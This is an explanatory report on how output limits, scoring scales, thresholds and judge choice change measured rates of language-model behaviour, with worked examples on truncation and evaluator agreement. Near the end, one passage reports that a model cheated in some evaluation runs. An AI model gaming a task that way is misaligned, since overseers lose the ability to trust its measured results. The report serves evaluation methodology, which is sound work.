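# How output limits, scoring scales and the choice of evaluator change measured language model behaviour

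## From a model's output to a reported number

A behavioural evaluation of a language model measures how often, or how strongly, the model's answers show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or giving dangerous instructions. Researchers send the model a set of prompts, score each answer, and report the average as a figure such as "the model refuses 12% of requests". The same model can get a different figure if researchers change how much text it may write, how finely they score that text, or who or what does the scoring.

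Given a prompt, the model produces text in tokens (word pieces) until it emits an end marker or reaches the output limit, the largest number of tokens it may produce for one answer. Some pipelines then shorten the text, for instance by passing only its first few hundred tokens to the next step. Stopping at the output limit and shortening the text afterwards are both forms of truncation. An evaluator then scores the remaining text. The evaluator can be a string-matching rule, a trained classifier, a person, or a prompted language model, which researchers call a judge. If the score has more than two possible values, an answer is labelled as showing the behaviour when its score is at or above a threshold. The reported rate is the share of answers with that label.

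Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety studies have no common standard for text length, with some fixing the number of tokens the model generates and others fixing the number the judge receives.

### One answer, five labels

Suppose researchers want to know how often a model writes fake customer reviews on request. One prompt asks for a five-star review of a restaurant the user has never visited. Suppose the model's answer is 400 tokens long. In the first 150 tokens, it says "I'm sorry, but I can't help with fake reviews" and explains why such reviews mislead diners. It then offers an example "for illustration only" and writes a complete review, ready to post.

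With an output limit of 100 tokens, the output ends before the review begins, so any evaluator, however good, receives only a refusal. A limit of 512 tokens lets the model finish the review, but if the pipeline passes on only the first 150 tokens for scoring, the evaluator still receives a refusal. With a limit of 200 tokens, the text breaks off a few sentences into the review, and the label depends on whether a started review counts.

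If the evaluator receives the whole text, a string-matching rule that searches for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I can't" finds both in the first line and records a refusal. A judge asked "Did the model write the review?" will probably answer yes, although the apology can influence judges too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences about which text was safer by up to 98%.

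The scale affects the result even if the judge stays the same. A judge asked to score from 0 to 10 how fully the answer carries out the request might give 6, because the review is complete but comes with warnings. That score counts as compliance if the threshold is 5 but not if it is 7. The score itself depends heavily on the anchors, the written descriptions of what each score means. The warnings don't affect the score if the anchor for 10 is "contains a usable review", but they lower it if the anchor is "complies without reservation".

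| Output limit | Evaluator and scale | Threshold | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | any | any | did not comply |
| 512 tokens | string-matching rule, yes/no | none | did not comply |
| 512 tokens | judge, yes/no | none | complied |
| 512 tokens | judge, 0–10, score of 6 | 5 | complied |
| 512 tokens | judge, 0–10, score of 6 | 7 | did not comply |

Each row is a specification, one complete combination of output limit, scale, threshold and evaluator. How much the reported rate varies between rows depends on how many answers open with a refusal but then comply. If the yes/no judge finds 120 compliant answers in 1,000, and 30 of those open with a refusal, the rate is 12% under the judge but 9% under the string-matching rule, which misses those 30.

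In addition to these choices, a newsletter post on how to run benchmarks by the research organisation Epoch AI covers the prompt template, the sampling settings, the scaffold (the software that operates a model as an agent), the execution environment and the company that serves the model. Some of these companies cut answers off below the limit the researcher requested, so the actual output limit is sometimes lower than the one in the configuration file.

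### What more samples fix

If a model answers the same 1,000 prompts twice, the usual randomness in how it picks words may change the number of compliant answers from 120 to 113 or 126. The count will also change if the prompts are replaced with 1,000 new ones of the same kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first source of variation prediction noise (which answer the model happens to give) and the second data noise (which questions happen to be in the set). Judges also add noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error of a single score on a 10-point scale at plus or minus 1.2 points.

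All of this is random variation, and averaging reduces it. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent answers, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At a rate of 12% on 1,000 answers, the standard error is about one percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 14%. Four times as many prompts would halve the interval's width. Many safety datasets are much smaller than this. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends collecting several answers to each prompt, which reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

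Collecting more answers does not remove the string-matching rule's 3-point shortfall. Suppose careful readers of the full answers would also arrive at 12%. With 100 answers, the rule's 9% has an interval of about 3% to 15%, which contains 12% more or less by luck. The interval narrows to 7% to 11% with 1,000 answers and to 8.4% to 9.6% with 10,000, and both of these exclude 12%. To learn that the rule is 3 points low, the researchers need information from outside the pipeline, such as labels from people who read the answers in full.

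In simulations reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. The intervals left out the variance that comes from the choice of prompt wording and judge, which does not shrink as items are added.

A formula makes the separation explicit. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write each score as the sum of the model's average under a fixed panel of judges, an effect of the prompt, an effect of the particular answer, a constant offset for the judge, and a residual. Take *n* prompts, *m* answers to each, and *K* judges drawn at random from a panel of *T*, and write *P*, *A*, *J* and *E* for the variances of the prompt effects, answer effects, judge offsets and residuals. Then:

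variance of the reported mean = *P*/*n* + *A*/(*nm*) + *E*/(*nmK*) + (*J*/*K*) × (*T* − *K*)/(*T* − 1)

More prompts shrink the first three terms but not the last, which contains neither *n* nor *m*. With a single judge, the last term equals *J* however many prompts the study has, and it reaches zero only when the whole panel scores. Even then, the result is the panel's average and may still be wrong. If all the judges are lenient toward answers that begin with an apology, the average includes that leniency, a limit that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

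The output limit does not appear in the formula, but its effect is systematic in the same sense. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics problems. Scores varied widely between random seeds, and averaging ten runs removed most of that instability. Lowering the maximum number of output tokens also reduced accuracy by stopping models before they had finished, and averaging more runs would have measured that loss more precisely without removing it.

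Whether a shift counts as random or systematic depends partly on what the study repeats. A judge's severity is constant in a study that uses only that judge, but when a study divides its answers among several judges, differences in severity become variation that averaging can reduce. For choices that a study does not average over, Messing advises reporting how the estimate changes under the alternatives.

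### Levels, differences and rankings

A result can be reported as a level, such as "The model complied in 12% of answers", or as a difference, such as "Model B complied 8 points more often than model A" or a comparison of one model under two system prompts. A ranking keeps only the order. A choice of specification can distort the level without affecting differences or rankings, provided that it shifts all the scores being compared by the same amount.

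Evaluating two models with identical settings does not guarantee that their measured rates shift by the same amount. Suppose the true rates are 12% for model A and 20% for model B. An overstrict evaluator that adds 3 points to both gives 15% and 23%, so both levels are wrong but the 8-point difference is unchanged. An evaluator that catches only half of the compliant answers gives 6% and 10%, which halves the difference but keeps the order. If B often apologises before it complies and A mostly does not, the string-matching rule might give 9% for A and 7% for B, which reverses the order. An output limit can do the same if one model begins its actual answer later than the other.

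Zhu and colleagues had five models score one another, and themselves, on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support sessions scored from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges put the models in the same order, but the gap between the first and last model was 1.29 points when Llama 3.3 70B judged and 3.10 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Either judge would have been adequate for ranking the models, but a claim about how much better the best one was would have depended heavily on which judge was used. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation questions, the ranking also changed with the judge, and three different models came top. Similarly, Beyer and colleagues found that the disagreement between two widely used safety classifiers varied from model to model, so using the same classifier for every model does not make its errors cancel out in a comparison.

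Differences between two models can also be measured more precisely if both answer the same prompts. A prompt that elicits a behaviour from one will often elicit it from the other, and subtracting the results prompt by prompt removes that shared part of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends such paired differences. Rankings are less reliable than they look when models have similar scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that switching evaluation software usually changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was still enough to change the order of such models.

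The first question about a reported figure is how it will be used. A rule such as "release only if fewer than 5% of answers comply" depends on the compliance rate itself being accurate, so evidence that an evaluator ranks models well is not enough.

### Measuring agreement between evaluators

If the evaluator can change the label, running two evaluators shows how often they agree, but the raw percentage can be very misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two judges each flag 50 of 1,000 responses, so both report a rate of 5%, but only 5 responses are flagged by both. The judges agree on those 5 and on the 905 that neither flagged, which is 91% agreement. Yet they disagree on 90 of the 95 responses that at least one of them flagged.

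Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives the formula as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each flagged 5% of responses at random would both flag a given response with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree with probability 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.910 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each judge had flagged half of the responses, the same 91% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

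*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) shows the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. It compared failure categories for 7,763 cases across systems from two providers. Raw agreement was 95.1%, but over 96% of the cases on each side fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.29.

A low kappa also needs careful interpretation. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* objects that two raters may label most cases alike because most cases really are alike, and that kappa discounts this agreement as luck. For example, two judges who each flag a single, different response in 1,000 agree 99.8% of the time but have a kappa of about zero, which rests on just two responses. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) met this problem with six judges in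 *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave matching verdicts on refusal across translations of the same answers 99.4% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected relative of kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings) was 0.16. Refusals were very rare in that material. The paper sensibly reports both numbers, and it is worth reporting the raw counts too. In the example with 50 flags each, the counts show that the low kappa reflects real disagreement.

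This form of kappa suits categories. The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC). An ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1 whenever the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, but the ICC can be lower. For example, if one judge gives five responses 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and another gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the Pearson correlation is 1, although the judges never agree. With a flagging threshold of 5 or above, the first judge flags two responses and the second flags four.

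The ICC is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from differences between the responses. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain its two main forms. The absolute-agreement form counts a constant offset between raters as unwanted variance, and is 0.56 for the scores above. The consistency form ignores the offset and is 1 for the same scores, but it is lower when one judge's scale is stretched relative to the other's. For example, if one judge gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the other gives half of each, the correlation remains 1 while the consistency ICC falls to 0.80.

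Consistency may be enough for a ranking, but a rate that depends on a fixed threshold needs absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about selecting photographs above a set score. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both values whenever raters differ systematically, and a consistency value well above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of such differences.

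## Setting the output limit

If the output limit cuts off the part of an answer that matters, two evaluators can agree on every answer and both be wrong. The limit is usually a single number in a configuration file, called `max_new_tokens` or `max_tokens` in common software, and it is easy to leave at its default. In the work on reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the limit for the same mathematics competition ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

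### How the limit changes a score

The part of a response that gets scored often comes at the end. A model that solves a mathematics problem step by step, for example, writes the final number last. If it reaches the output limit before then, the evaluator finds no answer and records a failure, even if every step so far was right.

An evaluator can often label a behaviour such as compliance from the opening of an answer, but the label may be wrong, as with the fake review that followed a refusal. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how often a cut can remove the only relevant text. The study trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states) to pick the better of two replies, and cut their input at 384 tokens. In 615 of 8,000 test pairs, the two replies differed only after the cut, so the probe received identical inputs and returned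 a tie, which the scoring rule counted as an error. Keeping the end of the text instead of the beginning removed all of these ties, but it would be a poor choice for a behaviour that shows in the first sentence. A higher output limit would not have helped, because the cut happened during scoring.

String-matching rules have a different problem. Extra text can add matches but never remove them. Suppose a rule counts an answer as a refusal if it contains "I can't" anywhere, and a model complies for 300 tokens before adding "I can't guarantee that this will work". The answer counts as compliance at a limit of 256 tokens and as a refusal at 512. As the limit goes up, the measured refusal rate over a set of prompts can therefore only rise or stay the same. If researchers count an attack as successful whenever no refusal phrase appears, the measured success rate can only fall or stay the same.

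This setting caused real trouble in early research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test for such attacks, found that the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the substring-matching rules of earlier work. They counted at least nine different evaluation setups in previous papers and found no common value for the limit, so they considered comparisons across those papers effectively meaningless. Their definition of the success rate includes the limit explicitly:

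attack success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*ₜ(*xᵢ*), *y*)

Here *f*ₜ(*xᵢ*) is the model's output for test prompt *xᵢ* when it can generate up to *t* tokens, *y* is the harmful behaviour, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Changing *t* changes the quantity being measured, even with the same model, prompts and classifier. HarmBench set *t* to 512, which was long enough for its own, less length-sensitive metric to stabilise. That limit was sensible for models that answered directly, but a current reasoning model can use several thousand tokens before it starts its answer.

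### A sweep from 8 to 1,024 tokens

The clearest measurement of the effect is in Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). He ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. He changed only the output limit and kept the weights, the prompts and the rule for extracting the final number the same. The model used greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token.

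| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Nobody would publish an accuracy of 0.08%, or one problem out of 1,319, as a measure of mathematical ability. But 51.55% looks plausible for a mediocre model, and a reader who saw only the accuracy column would have no reason to doubt it. The truncation rate of 59.2% shows that the output limit cut off more than half of the responses, so this score isn't a reliable measure of ability either.

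The truncation rate does not measure how many correct answers are lost. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the answers had finished, yet 51.55% counted as correct, so at least a tenth of all the answers were cut off after the right number had appeared. Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens let about 37 more answers finish but increased the number of correct ones by only 15. Some of those 37 were probably wrong anyway, and others may already have been counted as correct at 512 tokens.

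Between 128 and 512 tokens, where this curve is steep, the score depends heavily on how concisely a model writes. A model with the same mathematical ability but shorter solutions would have scored much higher at 256 tokens but only slightly higher at 1,024.

### Reasoning that uses up the limit

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Users often don't see this text, but in many setups it counts towards the same limit as the answer. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode turned on, Verma set a total limit of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens, the mean answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. Verma warns against comparing this accuracy with that of a run at the same limit without thinking, because the two runs left very different amounts of room for the answer.

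Larger limits can cause the same problem on harder questions. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 62.4% with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 31.9% with a hard limit of 2,048, which truncated 93.3% of the outputs. Even 8,192 tokens can be too few. Qwen3.5-9B scored 36.8% with a context of about 8,000 tokens and 46.5% with about 16,000.

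A limit that is too low can therefore reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. In another comparison by Zeng and colleagues, turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and average output length from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens. Researchers comparing the two modes under a 2,048-token limit could easily conclude that thinking made the model worse.

In a safety evaluation, a model that reaches its output limit can appear to comply with fewer harmful requests than it would with a higher limit. If the reasoning uses up the whole limit, the answer is empty, and an evaluator that looks for dangerous instructions in the answer finds none. Researchers can decide how to count these outputs only if they know that the answers are missing. Verma recommends recording reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately wherever the format allows it. If a provider reports only the total,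 a sudden rise in empty or very short answers is a useful warning that the reasoning may be using up the limit.

### When the limit matters little

A high truncation rate is sometimes harmless. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions about facts that a later record has replaced. To check their output limit, they scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same outputs. Of the 348 outputs, 248 (71%) reached the 40-token limit and 60 reached the 256-token limit, but for all five models in the check, every item had the same correctness label at 40 tokens as at 256.

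In Verma's sweep, the truncation rate was lower, at 59%, but the loss was more than 40 points. The difference is probably due to where the answer appears in the output. A model that works through a mathematics problem gives the number at the end, whereas a model that answers a factual question can give the fact first and then elaborate. The loss depends on how many outputs stop before the answer, and the truncation rate is only an upper bound on that number.

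Some outputs would not finish under any practical limit. In another task in the same study, two Gemma models reached 256 tokens in 117 of 120 answers under one condition. In 103 of those answers, the model gave the complete, correct quantity and then kept writing. The study's main criterion required the model to stop by itself, so these answers counted as incomplete. They would have passed a criterion that required only the correct quantity.

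Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found outputs of this kind at a much larger scale. They trained versions of several small reasoning models to write at different lengths and found that accuracy often rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The longest answers may have caused this pattern by running into the evaluation's context limit of 32,000 tokens, so they re-evaluated one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a limit of 64,000. The pattern remained, and the truncation rates were about the same because most outputs that went past 32,000 tokens also went past 64,000.

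That result is good evidence that truncation did not cause the decline in this model. It also fits Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that responses close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but that longer responses were more error-prone even when complete. A long output often means the model is struggling, so raising the limit would not necessarily have corrected a wrong answer close to it.

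Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, compared the effect of the output limit with ordinary random variation. They had a small Qwen model answer 1,023 mathematics prompts 128 times each, and labelled a prompt as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They then repeated the evaluation with the limit raised from 1,024 tokens to 5,120, and the truncation rate fell from 9.6% to 3.2%.

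The Jaccard similarity of two sets of hard prompts is the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each label 100 prompts as hard and 90 of those prompts are in both sets, the similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82. Changing the output limit changed the labels no more than repeating the evaluation with the same limit did. The similarity was 0.898 between the two limits (95% interval 0.864 to 0.931) and 0.877 between two runs with the same limit (0.840 to 0.913).

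A similarity of 0.898 on its own might suggest that the longer limit changed about a tenth of the labels, but the plain rerun shows that sampling alone produces as much change. The test would miss a systematic shift smaller than the variation between reruns, and it measures which prompts count as hard, not the model's average accuracy. It also covers only evaluation, and training the model with a longer limit might have had a different effect.

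### Calibrating the limit

Because the same truncation rate can be harmless in one task and ruin the results in another, researchers need to measure its effect in their own setup. Verma recommends choosing the limit on a calibration sample, a set of prompts separate from the main evaluation. Researchers raise the limit until the truncation rate is near zero and the score is within a preset tolerance of its plateau. In his sweep, 512 tokens almost met this condition and 1,024 met it comfortably, but this result applies only to that combination of model, task, prompt format and reasoning mode.

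A flat score does not by itself show that the output limit is high enough. Verma's accuracy moved by less than 5 points between 8 and 128 tokens, and a researcher who stopped there could have mistaken the low, flat start of the curve for its plateau. Compliance rates are especially prone to this error. If a model usually opens with a warning of about 150 tokens, the measured rate may be close to zero at 50, 100 and 150 tokens and then climb steeply. The truncation rate, which is near 100% throughout that range, shows that the score has not yet reached a plateau.

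The truncation rate also bounds the remaining error, because raising the limit affects only the outputs that had reached it. If 2% of outputs are truncated, a higher limit can change the reported rate by at most 2 percentage points in either direction, provided that the model doesn't adapt to its limit and the evaluator gives the same text the same label. In Verma's sweep, 3.0% of answers were truncated at 512 tokens, and doubling the limit raised accuracy by 1.14 points, well within the 3-point bound.

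How low the truncation rate must be depends on the claim. The earlier release rule, for example, requires fewer than 5% compliant answers. If the measured rate is 4.5% and 0.2% of outputs are truncated, the rate would stay below 5% at any higher output limit. If 1% are truncated, it could rise to 5.5%. When two models are compared, the possible changes add up, so if 1% of model A's outputs and 6% of model B's are truncated, the difference between their rates could change by up to 7 percentage points.

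The calibration sample has to be large enough to show that truncation is rare. If none of 100 outputs reaches the limit, the true truncation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, the upper bound is about 1%. The sample should also include the kinds of prompt that produce long answers, because a limit based only on easy questions will be too low for hard ones.

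Truncation needs to be checked separately for each condition in a comparison, because a change to the prompt can also change the length of the output. *ALIAS* (2026) tested whether models had memorised specifications written in TLA+, a formal language for describing software systems. It replaced the names in each specification with random strings and measured how much worse the models did. Random strings split into more tokens than ordinary names, so the renamed outputs were more likely to reach the limit of 1,024 tokens. For two fine-tuned models, the truncation rate rose from 16.9% to 18.7% and from 13.5% to 16.9%. Some of the drop in correctness might therefore have come from the limit rather than from memorisation.

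A repeat analysis covered only the 43 of 90 tasks in which no output was truncated under any condition. Renaming still lowered correctness on unseen tasks by 9.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 16.3, so truncation does not explain the whole effect. But those 43 tasks were the shorter ones, and shorter specifications may be easier to memorise, according to the study. A higher limit for every condition would have avoided this selection. In general, all conditions should share a limit high enough for the one with the longest outputs.

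For some models, the truncation rate will never come close to zero. If doubling the limit leaves both the truncation rate and the score almost unchanged, as in Nohara and colleagues' test, further increases are probably a waste of computing time. A sample of the remaining truncated outputs is worth reading to find out whether the models are repeating themselves, have already answered, or are still making progress. A higher limit is likely to change the result only if they are still making progress.

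Verma asks for four pieces of information about length alongside every accuracy figure: the configured limit, the distribution of actual output lengths (ideally the median and some high percentiles), the share of outputs that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop generation. These details are just as useful alongside a refusal or compliance rate. If a report gives only "maximum 1,024 tokens", readers cannot tell whether the limit affected 0.2% of the outputs or 60%.

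### Generating once and scoring prefixes

Researchers can sometimes test several output limits with a single run. They generate each answer once at the longest limit, save it, and score its first 128, 256 or 512 tokens as if generation had stopped there. Separate runs at the seven limits in Verma's table would need up to 2,008 tokens for each problem, while a single run needs at most 1,024. The evaluator still has to score each prefix, so the saving is smaller if the evaluator is an expensive judge.

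The method works because the limit does not usually affect which tokens a model chooses. The model chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written, and the software stops generation at the limit. With greedy decoding, a run limited to 256 tokens should therefore produce exactly the first 256 tokens of a longer run. With random sampling, the two texts will usually differ, but the first 256 tokens of the longer run have the same probability distribution as the shorter run.

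Prefixes also give a cleaner comparison than separate runs. Any difference between the scores at 256 and 512 tokens comes from the additional text, whereas two sampled runs also differ by chance. Even greedy runs can diverge if the software changes. Verma found that switching only the attention backend, the code for one part of the model's computation, changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

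An output cut short to simulate a limit has to end where the real limit would have ended it. This requires counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), including any reasoning tokens that count towards the limit. It also requires saving the token sequence itself, because converting shortened text back into tokens can split it differently. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, avoided this problem by cutting the stored token sequences directly.

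Prefix scoring gives wrong results if telling the model its limit changes how it behaves. Carlon and colleagues compared ordinary runs of Qwen3-14B with runs in which the prompt announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. The announcement shortened the reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit had little effect. When the announced limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on a set of graduate-level science questions rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. At the same cut-off point, accuracy differed from the ordinary runs by at most 2 points, and not consistently in one direction, so prefixes of ordinary runs would have been a fair approximation here.

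The prefixes were a worse approximation when the prompt told the model to be concise and to prioritise an early usable answer. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, that instruction cut the median length of the reasoning from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was only 1.0 point, and its interval included zero. Using prefixes from uninstructed runs to evaluate the instructed model would therefore have been most misleading at the short limit, where researchers are most likely to want an estimate that takes little compute.

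Some models may adapt much more strongly. Zeng and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro in its prompt to think for at most 2,048 tokens, and it averaged 54.4% on their four mathematics sets. With a nominal limit of about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 88.0%. On the 30 problems from one competition, its accuracy rose from 10% to 80%. Because the lower limit was an instruction to the model, the gap may reflect rushed reasoning as well as any unfinished answers. Cutting off the longer outputs at 2,048 tokens would not reproduce what the model wrote under the instruction.

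Changing a model's reasoning-effort setting breaks the method for the same reason. Carlon and colleagues ran two gpt-oss models at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort reasoning on the same question to the same length and recorded the answer the model favoured at that point. Answers from the completed lower-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, mostly because that reasoning had already reached a conclusion. A truncated high-effort run is therefore a poor substitute for a low-effort run of the same length.

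When a model reaches the output limit before finishing, some evaluations close its reasoning section and immediately ask for a final answer. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, only 18.2% of the ordinary runs had finished with a correct answer by 512 tokens, but accuracy was 59.7% when unfinished runs also had to choose an option. To reproduce such a pipeline, researchers need to obtain a new answer from the model at every cut-off point. Conversations with several turns need similar care, because shortening the model's first reply can change every later turn.

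In all these cases, it is safer to run the evaluation separately at each limit, with the prompt and settings the model would really have. Separate runs reintroduce the random variation that prefixes avoid, so the evaluation should be run twice at one limit or more, as in Chakma and colleagues' comparison. If the score differs no more between two limits than between two identical runs, the evaluation gives no evidence that the limit matters.

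## Counting outputs that were cut off

Some outputs usually reach the output limit before they finish, even when the limit is carefully chosen. Researchers can count these outputs as failures, drop them, run them again with a longer limit, or report the range of rates that the missing endings allow. The choice hardly matters if 0.2% of outputs are incomplete, but at 30% it can determine which of two models looks better.

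### Four ways to count them

Suppose two models each attempt 1,000 problems. Model A finishes 950 answers, and 62% of those are correct. Model B finishes only 700, but 70% of those are correct. A therefore has 589 correct answers and 50 incomplete ones, while B has 490 correct and 300 incomplete.

Let *r* be the truncation rate and *p* the success rate among complete outputs. Counting the incomplete outputs as failures gives a rate of *p*(1 − *r*), and dropping them gives *p*. Treating them as unknown gives a range for the rate if all outputs had been finished, from *p*(1 − *r*) if all the incomplete ones would have failed to *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* if all would have succeeded.

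| Treatment of incomplete outputs | Model A (*r* = 5%, *p* = 62%) | Model B (*r* = 30%, *p* = 70%) | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 58.9% | 49.0% | A |
| Drop | 62.0% | 70.0% | B |
| Report bounds | 58.9% to 63.9% | 49.0% to 79.0% | undecided |

The two ranges overlap, so these results don't show which model would do better without the limit. If at least half of B's incomplete answers would have been correct, B is at least as good as A, however many of A's would have been. If fewer than a third of B's would have been correct, A is better.

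Counting incomplete outputs as failures makes sense when the limit is part of what the researchers want to evaluate. An incomplete program is no use to a programmer, so if a product has the same limit, 49% fairly describes how often B would help. But if the researchers chose the limit to save money, 49% is a poor measure of B's ability. In a safety evaluation, where the equivalent default is to record an incomplete answer as "did not comply", the upper bound is the more cautious figure.

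Dropping incomplete outputs means assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the complete ones. This is rarely safe to assume, because hard problems tend to produce long answers, so dropping those answers removes more of the hard problems and raises the score. It also leaves A and B with different sets of problems. Comparing the models only on problems that both finished, as *ALIAS* did with its formal specifications, gives them the same set but leaves mostly short tasks.

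Researchers can rerun the cut-off outputs with a longer limit to get the missing answers, but starting them from scratch can bias the results. Suppose a model answers a question briefly and correctly half the time, and at length and wrongly the other half, so its true success rate is 50%. If researchers rerun only the long answers that reached the limit, half of the new attempts will be short and correct, and the measured rate will rise to 75%. Continuing each saved output from where it stopped avoids this, as does rerunning every prompt with the longer limit.

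Bounds need no assumption about the missing endings, but they can be wider than necessary. If an incomplete output already contains a working program or a full set of dangerous instructions, researchers can count it as a success and treat only the other cut-off outputs as unknown. Bounds also leave out sampling error. With 1,000 prompts, adding the usual 95% margin at each end widens A's range to about 56–67% and B's to about 46–82%. More prompts would shrink these margins, but the 30-point gap between B's bounds would remain.

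The same choice arises whenever an output has no usable score. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) had nine reference models attempt newly generated test prompts 40 times each, and excluded verdicts that its software could not parse. If 18 of 40 attempts pass and 4 verdicts are unreadable, excluding those 4 gives a pass rate of 50%. Counting them all as failures gives 45%, and counting them all as passes gives 55%. The gap is small, but the unreadable verdicts could still bias the results if they come mostly from one model or one kind of answer.

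In June 2026, the research organisation METR found a much larger gap when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some runs. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if the cheating runs were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were dropped, and over 270 hours if they were counted as valid.

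### The choice in a coding benchmark

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), a coding study, shows how much the treatment of incomplete outputs can matter even with a very high limit. It tested whether a model does better when several fresh instances of it share the work through common files than when it answers in a single call. The study used 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs each submitted program against hidden tests. Each model made five single-call attempts at every problem, for a total of 500 runs per model. The limit was 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and a run that produced no code counted as a failure.

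Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reached this limit in 150 of its 500 single-call runs. Only 35 runs contained no code, because in many of the others the model had written a complete program and then kept checking it. Failing every run that reached the limit would have discarded those programs.

The researchers let this model generate up to 250,000 tokens, then calculated the 128,000-token score by treating the same runs as if they had stopped at that limit. They also excluded runs that produced no code from the scoring.

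| Model and limit (single call) | Runs at the limit | Runs without code | Empty runs fail | Empty runs dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 128,000 | 150 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 250,000 | 124 | 21 | 70.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, 128,000 | 0 | 0 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, 128,000 | 3 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |

Excluding the empty runs at the shorter limit gave Qwen3.8-27B a higher score than it achieved with almost twice as many tokens. With the extra tokens, the model wrote 16 more correct programs, but 21 runs still produced no code. In eight of those, the model became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens. One run repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. These are failures, and leaving them out makes the score too high.

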